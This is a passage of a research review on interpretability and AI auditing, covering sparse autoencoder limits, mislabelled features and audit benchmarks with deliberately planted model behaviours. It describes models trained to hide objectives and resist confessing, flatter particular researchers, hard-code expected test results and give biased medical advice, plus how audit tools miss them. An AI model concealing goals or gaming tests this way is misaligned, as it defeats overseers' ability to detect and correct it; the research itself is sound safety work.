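Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, in which the back-row pieces start in shuffled positions. The best probe's score for knight outposts fell from 83.6% to 72.4%, which they attribute to memorised patterns in the model. But the probe was trained only on ordinary chess, which could also explain the drop. A probe trained only on Chess960 did no better (72.5%), though it had just 40 examples of each concept.

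The study compares layers within one model, so it doesn't test Olah's curve, which would require comparing weaker and stronger models. It also provides little evidence about language models, because a chess program learns from board positions and has no human prose to pick up human concepts from. It is mainly useful as a warning that where auditors place a probe can affect whether they find a concept.

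### Counting the concepts people lack

Pierucci and colleagues set out the case for concepts beyond human reach more formally. They write $M$ for all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and $H$ for those that people can adequately relate to concepts they have. The rest is the "xeno-semantic space",

$$X=M\setminus H,$$

and its members are "xeno-representations". To count as a representation, a structure must track some regularity and play a reproducible part in the model's computation.

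The boundary of $H$ depends on what counts as adequate, and it changes as people learn. If the same definition covered image networks, some of the features a network used to predict sex from retinal photographs would have moved from $X$ to $H$ once researchers had named the markers. A feature in $X$ today may therefore still be translatable.

Their first argument compares the number of possible distinctions with the number of possible descriptions. Let $Z$ be the set of a model's possible internal states. A property is any subset of $Z$, such as the set of states in which a direction for refusing requests is active. If $Z$ is infinite, Cantor's theorem implies that it has uncountably many subsets, too many for even an infinite list to include. Finite descriptions, whether in words, mathematics or computer code, can all go on one infinite list, so some properties have no finite description.

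The proof is valid, but it applies equally to a thermostat. If temperature varies continuously, there are uncountably many sets of temperatures, and almost none have a finite description. The thermostat uses only one or two of these sets, such as "below 20 degrees".

A real network could not use a property that is impossible to describe. Computers store its weights with limited precision, so the weights and code are a finite description of everything the network computes. Someone could in principle use that description to specify any property the network uses.

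Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that real networks have finitely many states, and they say the issue then becomes how long a property's description must be. A layer of 20 on-off units has 1,048,576 states and about $10^{315{,}653}$ possible properties, but only $10^{2000}$ different texts of 1,000 characters can be written with 100 symbols. Nearly all the properties would need a longer text. However, training doesn't pick properties at random, and the few that a network uses might all have short descriptions. Pierucci and colleagues grant that whether models use any properties without short descriptions is an empirical question.

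A better argument in the same paper addresses why researchers keep finding familiar concepts when networks can represent so many things, a puzzle the paper compares to Fermi's question about extraterrestrial life. The paper's explanation is that most methods look for familiar things. Probes need labels, and steering directions usually come from contrasts that a researcher has chosen. Even when a method needs no labels, researchers often judge its results by whether they can label them afterwards.

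Suppose a model uses 1,000 features, and a researcher tests for 100 human concepts and finds 80. The researcher could get this result whether people could name 950 of the features or only 300. Repeatedly finding human concepts therefore shows that models have many of them, but not what share of the models' features they make up.

This bias is a good reason to distrust the impression that models think almost entirely in human terms, but it is not evidence that the impression is false. The bias varies between methods. The search for new concepts in AlphaZero, for example, started from the program's own activity instead of human labels. Sparse autoencoders leave some of a model's activity unexplained, and researchers can measure how much.

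Pierucci and colleagues propose three tests for a structure in a model that might be a concept people lack. Researchers must be able to find the structure repeatedly, and changing it must have effects that changing a random direction of similar size does not. Attempts to describe it must also remain weak or unstable while the structure stays the same. The first two tests are sound, but the third partly measures how hard people have tried to describe the structure, so a structure could pass because nobody has spent long enough trying.

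The paper reports no experiments, and its examples are hypothetical. In one, a single feature responds to a misleading promise in a conversation, a musical cadence that avoids the expected final chord, a legal exception that changes how a rule is read, and a branch near the end of a program that changes its output. People might describe this feature as "an expectation that turns out wrong", which could be close but not exact.

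An auditor who examined this feature only in dialogue would probably call it "deception". Strengthening it might make the model's dialogue more deceptive, which would seem to confirm the label. The auditor would discover the mistake only by also testing the feature on music, law and program code.

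## How much of a language model's internal activity human descriptions capture

Researchers can find hundreds of human concepts inside a language model without knowing what share of the model's activity those concepts account for. Sparse autoencoders make the share easier to estimate. Each one learns a dictionary of components, and researchers can measure how much of a layer's activity the dictionary reconstructs and then test their descriptions of the components. These descriptions may still miss some of the activity, because the dictionary may not reconstruct all of it, researchers may be unable to label some components, and some labels may be wrong.

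### Replacing activity with its reconstruction

Let $x$ be a layer's activity at one token, written as a list of a few thousand numbers. A sparse autoencoder approximates it by

$$\hat x=b+\sum_i a_i(x)\,v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of component $i$, $a_i(x)$ is how active that component is, and $b$ is a constant. Training lowers the squared error $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$ while keeping most of the $a_i$ at zero. A dictionary may have tens of thousands of components, of which perhaps fifty are active at a time.

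To test whether the missing part matters, researchers run the model on ordinary text, put $\hat x$ in place of $x$ at one layer and let the later layers continue. They then measure the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that really comes next. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compare the damage with what happens when zeros replace the activity. One minus that ratio is the share of the loss that the dictionary recovers:

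$$1-\frac{L_{\text{dictionary}}-L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zeros}}-L_{\text{original}}}.$$

Suppose the loss is 2.0 with the original activity, 2.3 with the dictionary's reconstruction and 12.0 with the activity replaced by zeros. The dictionary then recovers 97% of the loss. Almost any reconstruction would score well on this measure, because using zeros raises the loss so much. The 0.3 rise in loss still means that the probability of the right next token typically falls by about a quarter.

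The measure also averages over ordinary text. If a missing feature matters at one token in 100,000 and raises the loss there by 5, the average rises by only 0.00005. An auditor looking for a rare behaviour would learn almost nothing from this average. A dictionary can also reconstruct activity well with components that nobody understands.

### What the dictionaries leave out

Leo Gao and colleagues reported in 2024 that reconstruction error falls as dictionaries grow but levels off above zero. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Smith and Tegmark examined this error, $x-\hat x$, in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They tried to predict it from $x$ with a linear formula, using about 247,000 tokens of text.

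The formula predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the dictionary. It predicted the size of the error better, usually explaining 70% to 95% of the variation. Engels and colleagues infer that the dictionaries mostly fail to learn some large groups of directions. Large dictionaries also tended to do badly on the same tokens as small ones.

The linear error is the predictable part of the error, and the nonlinear error is the rest. With the number of active components held fixed, the linear error shrank as the dictionaries grew. The nonlinear error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers studied, though it also shrank a little in some other layers.

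The nonlinear part may therefore not consist of ordinary components that a larger dictionary would capture. One test of this used a linear formula to predict the size of each part of the error. Such a formula can predict a vector's squared length if the vector is a sum of on-or-off features in nearly perpendicular directions, because the squared length is then a sum of fixed amounts for the features that are on. The nonlinear part's size was harder to predict than the linear part's, which suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer features of this kind.

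Engels and colleagues also trained a new dictionary on each part. The one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part. Automatic labels for its components also scored about five percentage points lower. These differences are modest, so the two parts may be less distinct than their names suggest.

Several ordinary explanations could account for the leftover error.

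| Explanation | What would support it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The dictionary lacks some ordinary components | Larger dictionaries leave less error | True of the linear part |
| The autoencoder picks the wrong components from its dictionary | A better choice from the same dictionary reduces the error | Total error fell by 3–5%, the nonlinear part hardly at all |
| The model stores some features along curves | Researchers find such curves | Found for weekdays and months, but their share of the error is unknown |
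| The error is noise that the model ignores | Restoring it does not improve predictions | Restoring the nonlinear part did improve them, roughly in proportion to its size |

The last row is evidence that dictionary error is not just harmless noise, though it is weaker evidence than it seems. Wes Gurnee reported that dictionary error raised a model's loss more than random changes of the same size. In follow-up work, the difference disappeared when researchers replaced the random changes with changes that pointed from one real activity vector towards another. So some of the increase in loss may be what any sizeable change along directions the model uses would cause.

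A dictionary of directions can reconstruct a curve imperfectly even when the curve is easy to describe. Suppose a model stores the time of day as a point on a circle, and the dictionary has twelve directions, like the hours on a clock, but uses only one at a time. It misses 2.3% of the variation on average, because most times fall between two hours. An auditor would see twelve components and a small unexplained remainder, while someone who knew about the circle could describe all of it as "time of day". With 24 directions the remainder falls to 0.6%, so a simple curve like this would not produce an error that stays constant as the dictionary grows, unless training used the new components for something else.

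A dictionary can also miss familiar concepts. Feldhus and Kopf cite a 2025 report by Smith and colleagues that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes. If a probe detects a familiar concept better than any component does, the dictionary has lost or scattered information about that concept. In 2024, an Anthropic team built a dictionary of about 34 million components for Claude 3 Sonnet and believed that a complete one would need orders of magnitude more.

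The figures from Engels and colleagues are for dictionaries from 2024, and better ones may leave less error. Reconstruction error measures only how much a particular dictionary misses. Nobody has tried to describe most of the missing part, so it is unknown whether a description exists.

### Components that nobody can label

The language model that writes the labels for a published dictionary nearly always produces one, so a component that nobody can describe tends to have a strange label rather than a blank.

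In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) checked Anthropic's claims about interpretable features on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, using public dictionaries with about 32,000 components per layer. They found several components that had narrow labels but were active on almost all tokens. One in layer 15 had a label about climate change and was active on 96.67% of tokens. Another, in layer 7, had a label about financial and regulatory terms and was active on 96.55%.

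Nobody could tell from either label what the component does on a recipe or a love letter. The labelling model receives only the passages that activate the component most strongly, and passages on climate change may be among them for some incidental reason. A component that is nearly always active might do something simple, such as track position in the text. Researchers would have to compare its activity with properties such as position and sentence length before they could reasonably call it indescribable.

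Pierucci and colleagues separate identifying a representation from interpreting it. Component 3179 of layer 15 has a number and a direction, so even without knowing what it means, researchers can record when it is active and what happens when they change it. In this respect, an unlabelled component is more useful to an auditor than unreconstructed activity, which has no number or direction to identify it.

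A label can be useful even when the component it describes responds most strongly to something unrelated. Ronge and colleagues found components that respond far more strongly to the hidden marker at the start of every text than to any word. One had the label "monetary values and financial information", and strengthening that component pushed the output towards that subject, though somewhat erratically.

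A component may also be hard to label because a larger dictionary can split a familiar concept into several components. In Anthropic's work, a single San Francisco component in a dictionary of one million became two in a dictionary of four million and eleven in the largest one. Each fragment can look meaningless by itself. For instance, if a twelfth component responded to San Francisco only in sentences about rent, an auditor who saw a few of its passages might not find the connection, though the whole group would be easy to name.

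The best-known early attempt to describe every neuron in a language model had poor results. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons they studied in GPT-2 XL. Another model used each description to predict how active the neuron would be on new text, and the score was the correlation between predicted and real activity. According to Feldhus and Kopf, only about 1,000 neurons (0.3%) scored 0.8 or higher. But one phrase may not be enough to describe a neuron, and the score also depends on how well a language model can turn a phrase into numbers, so the low scores don't show that most of these neurons are impossible to describe.

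### Good labels in untrained networks

Heap and colleagues tested whether a high label score shows that researchers have found something the model learned. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and replaced the weights with random numbers, which left networks that predict text very badly. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the networks' activity. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 components from each autoencoder and used each label to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the right ones.

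In many settings, the labels for random networks scored about as well as those for trained ones. The gap was wider for the smallest models than for the larger ones. As a control, the team gave a trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of a token. Labels for this control scored near chance, which shows that the test can give low scores.

A random network still passes on information about which token it has just read. A component that responds only to the word "coffee" is easy to describe, and its label will be right. To detect such components, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy

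$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the component's total activity on its strongest examples. With base-2 logarithms, $H$ is 0 for a component that responds to one token and 3 if its activity is spread equally over eight. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer. In random networks it stayed lower, so their components remained tied to single words.

An average label score cannot by itself show that researchers understand a model. If ninety out of a hundred labels are good, they might describe the model's reasoning, or they might only describe components that detect particular words. This ambiguity does not show that the labels in trained models are wrong, nor is it a reason to think that the more abstract components lack descriptions.

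### Coffee and coffins

The replication by Ronge and colleagues also tested whether individual labels were accurate, and some were. A component in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers strengthened it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Components for regret, lists and phrases such as "would have" also behaved as labelled.

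Some labels did not accurately describe what their components responded to. A component in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote about a funeral using "casket" instead of "coffin". A component labelled "Morocco" responded to "mor" in "morsel" and "morals". Another, labelled as concerning exposure to hazards or influential experiences, responded just as readily to the exposure of a photograph.

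A better description is easy to find in all three cases. "The letters coff" is odd as a concept but clear, and it predicts both the activity and the effect of steering. The labelling program produced a more meaningful phrase than the evidence supported, presumably because most words beginning with "coff" in its examples were about coffee.

Layer 18 had five components with labels about coffee, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". The researchers chose ten words or phrases to fit each label and checked which component responded most to them. The component with the matching label had the strongest response for only two of the five lists. The component labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" responded largely to phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", so it was active for "cup of poison" but not for "coffee" alone.

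If the dictionary split one coffee concept into five pieces, the labels exaggerate the differences between the pieces. An auditor who reads the labels could believe that the model has a separate concept of café culture. This error also comes from the descriptions, and it leads the auditor to count too many human concepts.

Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and don't claim that they are representative, so an auditor can't use the findings to estimate how many labels are wrong. But the findings show that a wrong label can pass a casual check, because the coffin component would look like a coffee component in almost any text that doesn't involve a funeral.

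### Several descriptions for one component

A single phrase cannot fully describe a component that responds to several things, so *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) gives each component five descriptions. The method collects 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a component's activity, sorts them into five groups by meaning and asks a language model to describe each group. One neuron in GPT-2 XL, which an earlier list had marked as possibly having a single meaning, responded to numbers, indefinite articles and several other things.

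To score each description, another model wrote ten passages that fit it. The score is the probability that the component is more active on one of these passages than on a random one, so a useless description should score about 0.5.

| Components | Earlier method | Average of the five descriptions | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
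| GPT-2 Small, sparse autoencoder | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope, sparse autoencoder | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The last column overstates how well the method works, because each description was scored on only ten passages and scores vary a good deal by chance. If all five descriptions were useless and their scores independent, the best of them would still average about 0.61. The scores for neurons in GPT-2 XL are clearly higher than that, and those for neurons in Llama probably are, so at least one of the five descriptions usually captured something. For sparse autoencoder components there was no gain.

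Kopf and colleagues think these results support recent doubts about whether sparse autoencoders make models easier to interpret. The test could also explain the low scores. A sparse component is inactive on most text, and a description gets no credit when the component is inactive on both passages. The ten passages may not have met the narrow condition that activates it.

Seven people also described groups of passages for eight components and rated how varied the groups were. Their ratings broadly agreed with the method's. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether people with more time or more examples would have written better descriptions than the language model did.

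The method can return only what a language model can put into a short phrase, and more examples would not remove this limit. Kopf and colleagues say it may fail to capture graphs and algorithms, both of which can be described exactly in mathematics or code. A component that carried out one step of long division might therefore get five poor labels even though a formula could describe it fully.

### The same sentence in two alphabets

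A label can also be correct where researchers checked it but wrong elsewhere. People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert one into the other without losing anything. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used this to change a sentence's script while keeping its language, wording and meaning the same.

Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian through Gemma 3 27B, along with rewordings of each. He first measured how much the dictionary components active at the end of two texts overlapped, dividing the number active for both by the number active for either. An English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it scored 0.39 on average, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. The model evidently has components that respond to meaning across languages.

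He then picked components that were active for both the English original and the Russian rewording and whose published labels described a subject, such as "political leaders". If the label is right, the component should also be active for other versions of the same sentence. The table shows how often the components were inactive for those versions.

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian original | Serbian, Latin letters | Serbian, Cyrillic letters |
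|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

By layer 53, components missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English. This comparison is somewhat biased against Serbian because Karne selected the components by their response to English and Russian, and he treats the gap between languages as an upper bound. The comparison between Serbian's two alphabets doesn't have this problem. At layer 53, components missed the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as the Latin one (95% interval 1.23 to 1.48), although the two versions have exactly the same meaning.

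Karne suggests that components work best on the kinds of text a model saw most in training. English accounts for 40–45% of pages in a large public collection of web text and Serbian for less than 0.3%, with most of the Serbian probably in Latin letters. The pattern fits his suggestion, but he did not test it by varying the training data. A more general component may also take over when a specific one is inactive, in which case the model may have lost less than the table implies.

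This is more worrying than the coffins for an auditor who relies on a component labelled "deception", because the label could be accurate on every English example while the component misses a third of deceptive messages in another script. The remedy is again a longer description. One such as "political leaders, mostly in languages common in the training data" is clumsy but usable, and it would show the auditor where not to trust the component.

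### When steering fails

Researchers often use steering to confirm a component's label, but whether it works can also depend on the strength and the layer. Ronge and colleagues gave the model the opening "My favorite sport is" and strengthened the only component about tennis in layer 16. At the lower setting, the answer changed from baseball to soccer, with no mention of tennis. At twice that strength, the model discussed tennis, then moved on to other sports. In general, they found that steering worked best in middle layers, produced chaotic text in early ones and had little effect in late ones.

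Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why steering is unreliable. He used Llama 2 7B and 36 sets of two-choice questions about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. He computed each steering direction from the difference in the model's activity between examples that show a behaviour and examples that don't. Steering was more reliable when these differences pointed the same way across examples, and when the direction separated the two groups of examples well.

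Braun concludes that steering fails where no single straight direction represents the behaviour well. His evidence fits that explanation, though badly matched examples could also make the differences scatter. The behaviours in his data all had ordinary names. If researchers can't reliably steer towards behaviours that people understand, failure to steer a component as its label predicts is poor evidence that the component represents something humans have no concept for.

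### Turning activity into sentences

Some newer methods translate activity directly into words, without a dictionary. Kit Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced one such method, natural language autoencoders, in 2026. As Pierucci and colleagues describe them, one step turns a layer's activity into a description in ordinary language, and another rebuilds the activity from that description alone. The quality of the reconstruction measures how much information the description preserved.

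A natural language autoencoder has one important advantage over a label for a dictionary component, which applies to that component wherever it appears. The autoencoder describes the model's whole activity at one moment, and its description can include anything found there. Karne points out, however, that both kinds of description may be accurate on the inputs used to build them and fail on others.

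Accurately reconstructing a model's internal activity from a text description would show that the text contains the information, but people might still be unable to read it. Training rewards descriptions from which a network can reconstruct the activity, so the describing and reconstructing steps could come to use word choice or punctuation as a code. Experiments with scrambled sentences and number lists have shown that models can get information from text that human readers overlook. Having someone rewrite each description in their own words would help test for this. If the reconstruction stayed accurate, that would suggest it depends on what the sentences mean rather than how they are worded.

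A poor reconstruction of a layer's activity from a text description is also hard to interpret. A description of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can hold at most about 1,560 bits, while a layer with 5,000 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold 80,000. Real activity is far from random, so it may need far fewer bits, but a short description will usually lose something. The lost information might be noise, or detail that a longer text would have included.

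In 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, which, according to Pierucci and colleagues, identifies patterns of activity associated with a higher probability that the model will later output particular words. Gurnee's team calls the set of these patterns J-space and describes it as a kind of global workspace. J-space makes up only part of the model's activity, and comparing it with the rest is one way to investigate how much of that activity the model could put into words.

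That question covers only what the model itself can report, and people can describe more than that. An engineer can write down the equations for a cyclist's balance even if the cyclist can't explain how she does it. Similarly, a researcher could describe in one line a component that tracks open brackets in program code, even though the component might have no link to any later word for brackets. Activity outside J-space may therefore be easy for researchers to describe. Activity inside J-space is linked to a word, but that word may describe it only roughly, as "coffee" did for "coff".

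The Jacobian lens could not directly report a feature that has no description, because it finds patterns through their effect on words. A natural language autoencoder has to produce text, so it would probably produce the nearest familiar phrase or leave the feature out. The hypothetical feature that responds to both misleading promises and legal exceptions might be described as "expecting deception" in one text and "an exception applies" in another, with nothing to show that both descriptions refer to the same feature.

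A feature that human descriptions miss could still show up in the difference between the model's real activity and the activity reconstructed from those descriptions. Researchers could collect these differences over many texts and look for a recurring direction that changes the model's answers when they alter it. If they found one, the descriptions would have missed something the model uses, though a longer description, a curved representation or a formula might still capture it.

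## What audits with known answers show, and what they leave untested

An auditor who finds nothing in an ordinary model can't tell whether there was nothing to find. Researchers get around this by deliberately training a behaviour into a model, then asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the animals that biologists study as stand-ins for people.

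### Finding a planted behaviour

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The model had learned to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Their tools included sparse autoencoders, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting active components. With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The teams also can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

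Sheshadri's team therefore used an AI agent instead of human auditors, and 56 models instead of one. Each model was a copy of Llama 3.3 70B that they trained to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in many conversations. Others appear only in particular settings, such as when a model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

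Four models learned each behaviour, two from example conversations and two from 40,000 invented documents that described it. One model in each pair then imitated evasive answers, which taught it not to confess. The other also saw real confessions marked as bad answers, which made it harder to audit.

The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the audited model and set that model's system prompt, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It was told that there was a behaviour to find, and it ended each audit with ten guesses, which another model compared with the true description. Each figure in the table averages 896 audits, 16 per audited model.

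| Extra tool | What it lets the agent do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | Have the model continue plain text, from many openings that a helper model writes | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | Have the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | Choose the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| The same three without a helper | As above, but the agent writes the inputs itself | 34.5–35.0% |
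| Petri | Read conversations collected by an automatic tester | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Compare normal answers with answers steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools only send text to the model and read its replies. Tools that read or change the model's internal activity raised success from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. On models with the stricter training, these tools did slightly worse than chat alone. No tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stricter training.

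Sparse autoencoders made little difference overall but helped in one case. A model trained on documents was sceptical of laws regulating AI, and the agent noticed this in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent saw active components about AI governance, asked about AI policy, and found the behaviour in 8 of 16. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activity, raised this to 14 of 16.

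In another case the agent had the right evidence and still missed the behaviour. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that simply returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found a relevant component, for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A missed behaviour therefore doesn't show that the model used a feature without a name, since the auditor may have the name and not know what to do with it.

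### How the planting affects the result

Success rates like these may depend as much on how researchers planted the behaviour as on the tools. Szablewski and colleagues tested this by training small models, of about a billion weights, to hold false beliefs about baking cakes, to favour Italian food, or to bring up submarines in military conversations. They trained each behaviour with seven methods, adjusted so that the resulting models showed it about equally often.

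An investigator that read an activation oracle's answers identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time on average. The team then used the original models as teachers and trained new student models on their answers. The students had a different base model from their teachers, which kept subliminal learning out of the experiment. They showed the behaviour about as often as their teachers, but the investigator identified it only 16.3% of the time. The figure was 5.6% for students whose teachers had been trained with direct preference optimisation, a method that uses pairs of better and worse answers.

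One possible explanation is that the usual training texts are stylistically odd and leave traces that the tools detect. A student is trained only on its teacher's ordinary writing, so it doesn't acquire those traces. Szablewski's team also tried sparse autoencoders, but left them out of the main results because they produced so little valid signal.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that planting a behaviour can damage the rest of the model. They examined models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Some had been trained so narrowly on yes-or-no answers that they could no longer give a reason when asked. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with direct preference optimisation. The logit lens, which shows the words a layer's activity already favours, became most useful for uncovering the rule in the models whose general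 abilities recovered most.

More realistic training often made behaviours harder to find in Szablewski's models, whereas Wang's less damaged models were easier to interpret. These findings seem to conflict, but Szablewski's team varied how the behaviour got into the model, while Wang and colleagues measured the side effects. Wang's result is also a correlation for one of nine tools, so some other difference between the models could explain it. Both findings are good reasons not to assume that a tool's success rate on planted behaviours will hold for behaviours that arise by themselves.

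In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviours that nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an agent pick out odd answers and edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a small function in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the names had caused most of the errors.

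A second agent then saw only the original conversation and a proposed edit, and judged whether the edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools tested (activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders) improved its predictions. The result was the same when the researchers used models from two other developers as the predicting agent.

Karvonen's team attributes the contrast with planted behaviours to what the tools detect. A planted behaviour often appears in the activity as something foreign to the conversation, such as a secret word nobody has mentioned, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt. The tools' outputs mostly included both the cause and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output included such a link only 0.6% of the time.

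This is a demanding test for the tools because the cause is already in the conversation, which the agent can read. The researchers also barred the agent from altering the model's activity, since that would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The result is therefore evidence against using these tools to explain behaviours that a few prompt edits can explain, but weaker evidence about causes that nobody could find by reading the prompt.

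### Targets that fit into words

Sheshadri's benchmark can only test for behaviours that can be described in words. The researchers describe a behaviour to a model that acts it out, the auditing agent writes its guesses in sentences, and a judge compares the guesses with the description. An auditor that found all 14 behaviours every time might still miss every feature that can't be described in words.

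Testing natural behaviours doesn't automatically remove the limit. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out unstable cases because they did not expect anyone to predict them from a property of the model that people can currently put into words. In one such case, a trivial rewording changed a story's main character from "Sarah" to "Anna". Filtering is sensible for a fair test, but it removes the cases where an unnamed feature is most likely to matter. The tools did no better when the researchers put these cases back, though this doesn't show what caused the instability.

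Comparisons between tools have the same limit when they use familiar concepts. In a 2025 report by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, so an auditor who has a concept and labelled examples of it should probably start with a probe. But the comparison doesn't measure how well a tool finds concepts that nobody has labelled. A method that Beaglehole and colleagues published in 2026 also extracts concepts that its users choose in advance, so its accuracy measures how well it finds what people have already thought of.

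A test could avoid the limit by asking auditors to predict what a model will do rather than explain why. Wang's experiments with hidden decision rules already score auditors on predicting new decisions, but those rules are decision trees with at most four levels, which are easy to describe. None of these audits included a target like the arbitrary function with 420 parameters that Dubiński's students partly learned. The same scoring would work for that function, and an auditor who could predict its outputs without being able to explain them would get full credit.

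### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose there is a probability $p$ that a model contains a harmful mechanism. The audit's concepts cover a share $c$ of such mechanisms, and the auditor detects a covered one with probability $d$. If the auditor never raises a false alarm, the probability that a model with a clean audit is nevertheless harmful is

$$\frac{p\,(1-cd)}{p\,(1-cd)+(1-p)}.$$

The table uses invented but fairly generous numbers, with $p=10\%$ and $d=90\%$.

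| Share of harmful mechanisms covered | Share detected overall | Risk left after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 1.1% |
| 70% | 63% | About 4% |
| 10% | 9% | 9.2% |

The clean audit reduces the risk to about a ninth of its original level with full coverage but hardly changes it with 10% coverage, even though the auditor is just as skilled. Nobody has measured the uncovered share, so nobody knows which row is closest to a real audit.

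We can't estimate $c$ by measuring how much of a model's activity a dictionary fails to reconstruct, because that measurement covers all of the activity and $c$ concerns only harmful mechanisms. A model might have thousands of unnamed features for punctuation and layout, while all its harmful mechanisms use familiar concepts. It could also have very few unnamed features, with its harmful mechanisms depending on those few.

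Audits with planted behaviours help estimate $d$, and the estimates are often much lower than 90%. If an auditor detected covered mechanisms 58% of the time, the best rate in Sheshadri's benchmark, a clean audit would leave a risk of 4.5% even with complete coverage. That is slightly more than the risk left by a clean audit that misses 30% of the concepts but has a 90% detection rate. For now, better detection of describable behaviours may reduce the risk as much as a search for indescribable ones.

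The assumption of no false alarms also matters. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour and the agent always made ten guesses, so the success rates don't show how often it would flag a harmless model. If an auditor wrongly flagged 20% of harmless models, a clean audit with 10% coverage would leave a risk of 11.2%, which is higher than before the audit, because the auditor would flag harmless models more often than harmful ones.

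### Harm that shows in behaviour

The main reply to this worry is that auditors can notice a harm without naming its cause. Wang and colleagues trained models to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients and low doses for Asian patients. A doctor could change only the patient's sex in a case description and compare the two diagnoses. If the diagnosis changed for no medical reason, the doctor would have found the bias, whatever feature inside the model produced it.

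The benchmark results support this reply, because the most successful tools examined models' behaviour. Testing behaviour raises $c$ in the calculation, since it can catch mechanisms that no concept in the audit covers. Developers can also act on the results without understanding a model's internal activity, for example by keeping a biased model away from patients.

The reply fails when the harm appears only under conditions that nobody tests. With chat alone, Sheshadri's agent rarely discovered the models that flattered Anthropic researchers, presumably because it seldom claimed to be one. User sampling, in which the model writes the user's side of the conversation, solved this for the models with milder training against confessing. They produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts. This trigger was easy to recognise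 once it appeared, but an auditor could read a combination of unremarkable cues without noticing that it was a trigger.

Random testing works poorly when the trigger for a harmful behaviour is rare. Suppose the behaviour appears in one conversation in 100,000. An auditor who tries 10,000 random conversations has less than a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need about 300,000 for a 95% chance. A service with a million conversations a day would produce it about ten times daily. Some harms also can't be detected from a single conversation. A low dose recommended to one patient may look reasonable, and the bias becomes apparent only when someone compares many patients.

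### Comparing a model before and after training

Searching the training data for the trigger is unreliable, because subliminal learning can pass on a trait through data that looks harmless. An auditor can instead look for what the training changed in the model, an approach called model diffing. The auditor runs the versions from before and after that training on the same texts and subtracts one set of internal activations from the other. This method doesn't require a list of concepts.

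Szablewski and colleagues averaged such differences over 10,000 prompts and answers, then added the average to a model's activity while it answered unrelated questions. If the training had planted a bias towards Italian food, for example, the steered answers might mention pasta more often. An investigator compared the steered and unsteered answers and guessed the planted behaviour. The team also applied activation oracles and the logit lens to either the differences or the later model's activity alone. The differences gave better results wherever there was a usable signal.

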